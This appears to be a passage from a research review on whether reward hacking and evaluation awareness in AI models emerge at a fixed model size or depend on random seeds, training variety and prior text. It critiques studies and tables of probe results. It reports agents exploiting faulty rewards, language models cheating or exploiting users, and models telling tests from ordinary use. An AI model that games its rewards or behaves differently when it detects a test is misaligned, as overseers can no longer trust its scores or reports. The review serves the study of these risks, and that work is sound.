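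Random variation between training runs is a third possible explanation, which neither side of the dispute had considered much. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They used hundreds of random seeds, which set a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. At many model sizes, the networks formed two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

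As networks grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success at the size where successful runs began to outnumber failures. A researcher who trained one network per size would probably see that jump and could mistake the size where it occurred for the minimum the task requires, which was much lower. No one-layer network succeeded, however wide, but some three-layer networks did.

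Training only one network of each size can easily make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose four network sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of learning an exploit. If a researcher trains one network of each size, there is a 71% chance that the smaller networks will not learn the exploit and all the larger ones will. The switch comes at the second size in 15% of such experiments, at the third in 34% and at the fourth in 23%, so repeating the experiment would often put the apparent threshold at a different size.

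Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in language models. They reset the final layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model to random values, then retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. At 5%, most runs failed, and above 20%, all of them succeeded. A model three times as large succeeded consistently at 10%, so increasing the model's size had much the same effect as increasing the share of exam questions.

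### Sizes and seeds behind the sudden drops

The best-known claim of a threshold in reward exploitation comes from Pan and colleagues, who saw the true reward drop suddenly under four of their nine faulty rewards. They don't report how many training seeds they used for each network size. Each score averages 5 to 32 simulator runs of a trained policy, which reduces noise from the simulator but not variation between training runs. For five of the nine rewards, they list how many policies had a clear label of acceptable or problematic. The totals are 10, 12, 13, 16 and 23, across network sizes that differ by a factor of at least a hundred. These are too few policies to distinguish a real threshold from a gradual rise in the chance that training finds the exploit.

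Schaeffer and colleagues' argument doesn't directly explain the drops, because quantities such as commute time are continuous. But a policy that chooses between two strategies can switch abruptly while its skills improve smoothly. For example, suppose merging gives an average speed of 18 at every network size, while holding a car back gives an average that rises slowly from 17 to 19 as networks grow. A policy that always takes the faster option would start holding the car back as soon as that average passed 18, and commute times would suddenly worsen. The jump in behaviour would be real, but it wouldn't require the network to represent average speed as its goal.

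There is also no sign of a single network size at which agents become dangerous. For each reward in their detection experiments, Pan and colleagues picked a trusted network that behaved acceptably. In the merging task, this network had one layer of 4 units under one faulty reward and two layers of 96 units under another.

The language-model studies have better replication but aren't designed to locate a jump. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models with three seeds each and reported rank correlations between size and exploitation, which are equally high whether exploitation rises steadily or all at once. In the two environments where larger models exploited users more, exploitation correlated slightly more strongly with a general capability score (+0.90 and +0.76) than with parameter count (+0.81 and +0.72). With 11 models, that difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the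 idea that parameter count is what matters.

### Evaluation awareness across model sizes

The closest evidence on how a relevant representation changes with model size is for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that this ability grows smoothly with size, following a power law, across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

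The researchers built a probe for every layer of each model by comparing average activations on 203 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt suggested a test and the other suggested ordinary use. They applied each probe to 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset and calculated its AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a random item of one kind above a random item of the other, and is 0.5 for guessing. For each model, they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction and plotted that distance against parameter count.

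The evidence for a power law is weak. Chaudhary and colleagues report no exponent or measure of fit, and although they count 15 models, they name only ten in the four families they analyse. Five are Gemma 3 models, two are Llama 3.1, two are Phi-3 and one is GPT-OSS, so only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show a trend by itself. They left out a fifth family, Qwen 2.5, because its awareness didn't increase with size and its signal peaked in unusual layers. They suspected that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. But leaving out the family that doesn't fit makes the trend look more universal than it is.

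Factors other than model size also affect the score. Changing only the prompt template substantially lowered the GPT-OSS model's peak score. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score when researchers report only the best-scoring layer, although this bias is probably small with 400 items. A power law can't continue indefinitely here, because the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5.

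*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used a similar probe on the same dataset with 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether an item came from a test. In the table, a depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
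|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 52% |

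As model size increases, awareness fluctuates in Qwen 2.5 and falls in Gemma 2. The highest probe score came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which did barely better than chance when asked and gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items. Manek found no signs that the models had memorised the dataset, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen. Their training data could still have included text about AI evaluation in general.

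This isn't an exact replication, because the main analysis of Chaudhary and colleagues includes none of Manek's models. A power law might hold for Gemma 3 and not for Gemma 2. But Qwen 2.5 shows no steady increase in either study, and together the results rule out a law that covers every family.

In the two largest Qwen models, the signal was strongest in the first few layers. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers. But the first layers have done little processing, so it seems at least as likely that a probe there is picking up differences in vocabulary between test questions and ordinary requests.

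Neither study found a minimum model size for evaluation awareness. Even Manek's model with 0.5 billion parameters scored well above chance, so any minimum would be below the range he tested. Both studies used already trained models without varying their reinforcement learning, and neither tested whether a model represents what a grader rewards. A model could recognise an exam question from its wording without knowing what the grader rewards.

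### Why a tipping point would have no fixed size

A tipping point in training could make behaviour jump with size even if everything the model knows grows smoothly. In *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward takes over once training is diverse enough for its starting probability. With the simple estimate and the numbers used earlier, take-off requires:

M · p > 0.64

Here M is the boost from training on many related environments and p is the probability that the policy reasons about reward at the start. Suppose, purely for illustration, that larger models know more about graders, so that the log-odds of p rise by one with each doubling of size. The size at which reward-seeking takes over then depends on both the training and the earlier text:

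| Value of p for a model with 1 billion parameters | Critical size if M = 64 | Critical size if M = 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | About 24 billion | About 5 billion |
| 0.1% | About 5 billion | About 1 billion |

The critical size falls by a factor of about five if effective variety increases tenfold, or if the pretraining text makes the reasoning ten times as common. A developer could therefore measure a real threshold in one training set-up and find it at a different model size in the next. The assumption about size is also uncertain. Larger models may have better local skills from the start, which would narrow the gap that drives take-off and could raise the critical size or remove it.

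Experiments on a different problem show thresholds that move in this way. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a small transformer on tasks it could either memorise or solve by a general method. It switched sharply to the general method as the number of tasks increased, and near the switch, training could end in either solution. They found that the outcome depended on which method the network learned faster, rather than on whether it had run out of room to memorise. Changing the data could therefore move the threshold, but using a larger network wouldn't necessarily do so.

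*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a closer parallel to reward exploitation. It analyses reinforcement learning in which a policy's own assessment supplies the reward. In runs that collapse, the self-assessed reward climbs to 0.999 while accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50. In the paper's mathematical model, when the system is close to its critical size, roughly the first 100 passes through the data determine whether a run collapses. Making the coupling between tasks eight times stronger lowered the critical size from 5,750 to 60. Changing only the policy's initial confidence moved it between 189 and 8,740. These results show how far a tipping point can move when the starting conditions change, though the sizes don't translate into parameter counts.

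Prior knowledge also sets a limit that training cannot remove. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in its model of reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, a behaviour with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Real language models rarely assign exactly zero to anything, but a very rare behaviour may never appear in a finite sample, which has a similar effect. Chance also matters near a tipping point, as the small-sample simulations in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* showed. Outcomes across seeds should then form two clusters, like those Zhao and colleagues found.

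Golechha and colleagues found that documents about cheating led a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to cheat but not a 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model. This is the clearest evidence from language models against a single parameter count at which the change happens in every model. Some minimum capacity must exist, since a network with a handful of parameters can't represent a grader, but it may be far below the size at which ordinary training produces a policy that acts on that representation.

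### What the main studies varied

The last column of the table uses the four claims set out at the start, which range from the agent scoring well to its behaviour depending on a representation of the objective or grader.

| Study | What varied | Number of values | Strongest claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | 10 to 23 labelled policies for each of five rewards | Scores well |
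| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Share of informative levels | Several, down to 1 in 100,000 | Scores well |
| Gao and colleagues | Policy size | 2 | Scores well |
| Raychev and colleagues | Policy size | 4 | Scores well |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Model size and environment | 11 models, 3 environments, 3 seeds | Scores well |
| Hu and colleagues | Model size and documents about reward | A few sizes, 2 sets of documents | Represents the grader, in written reasoning |
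| Chaudhary and colleagues | Model size | 15 reported, 10 named | None directly: a probe separates tests from ordinary use |
| Manek | Model size | 11 models | None directly: a probe separates tests from ordinary use |
| Schoen and Nitishinskaya | Amount of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints from 1 run | Represents the grader, in written reasoning |
| Højmark and colleagues | Amount of reinforcement learning | 4 checkpoints from 1 run | Behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader |
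| Anthropic, on a version of Mythos 5 | Amount of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints from 1 model | Behaviour changes when researchers suppress the representation |

None of the studies, and apparently no other published study, varied both model size and the amount of reinforcement learning while testing what models believe about their graders. Most of the studies that varied size measured only scores, and the two that tested whether behaviour depends on a representation of the grader compared checkpoints of the same size. Hu and colleagues came closest by giving models of several sizes opposite accounts of reward hacking, but they didn't compare those sizes after different amounts of reinforcement learning.

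The growing grader gap in o3 is not enough to locate a tipping point either, because that would require several runs from slightly different starting points, and OpenAI's checkpoints all come from a single run.
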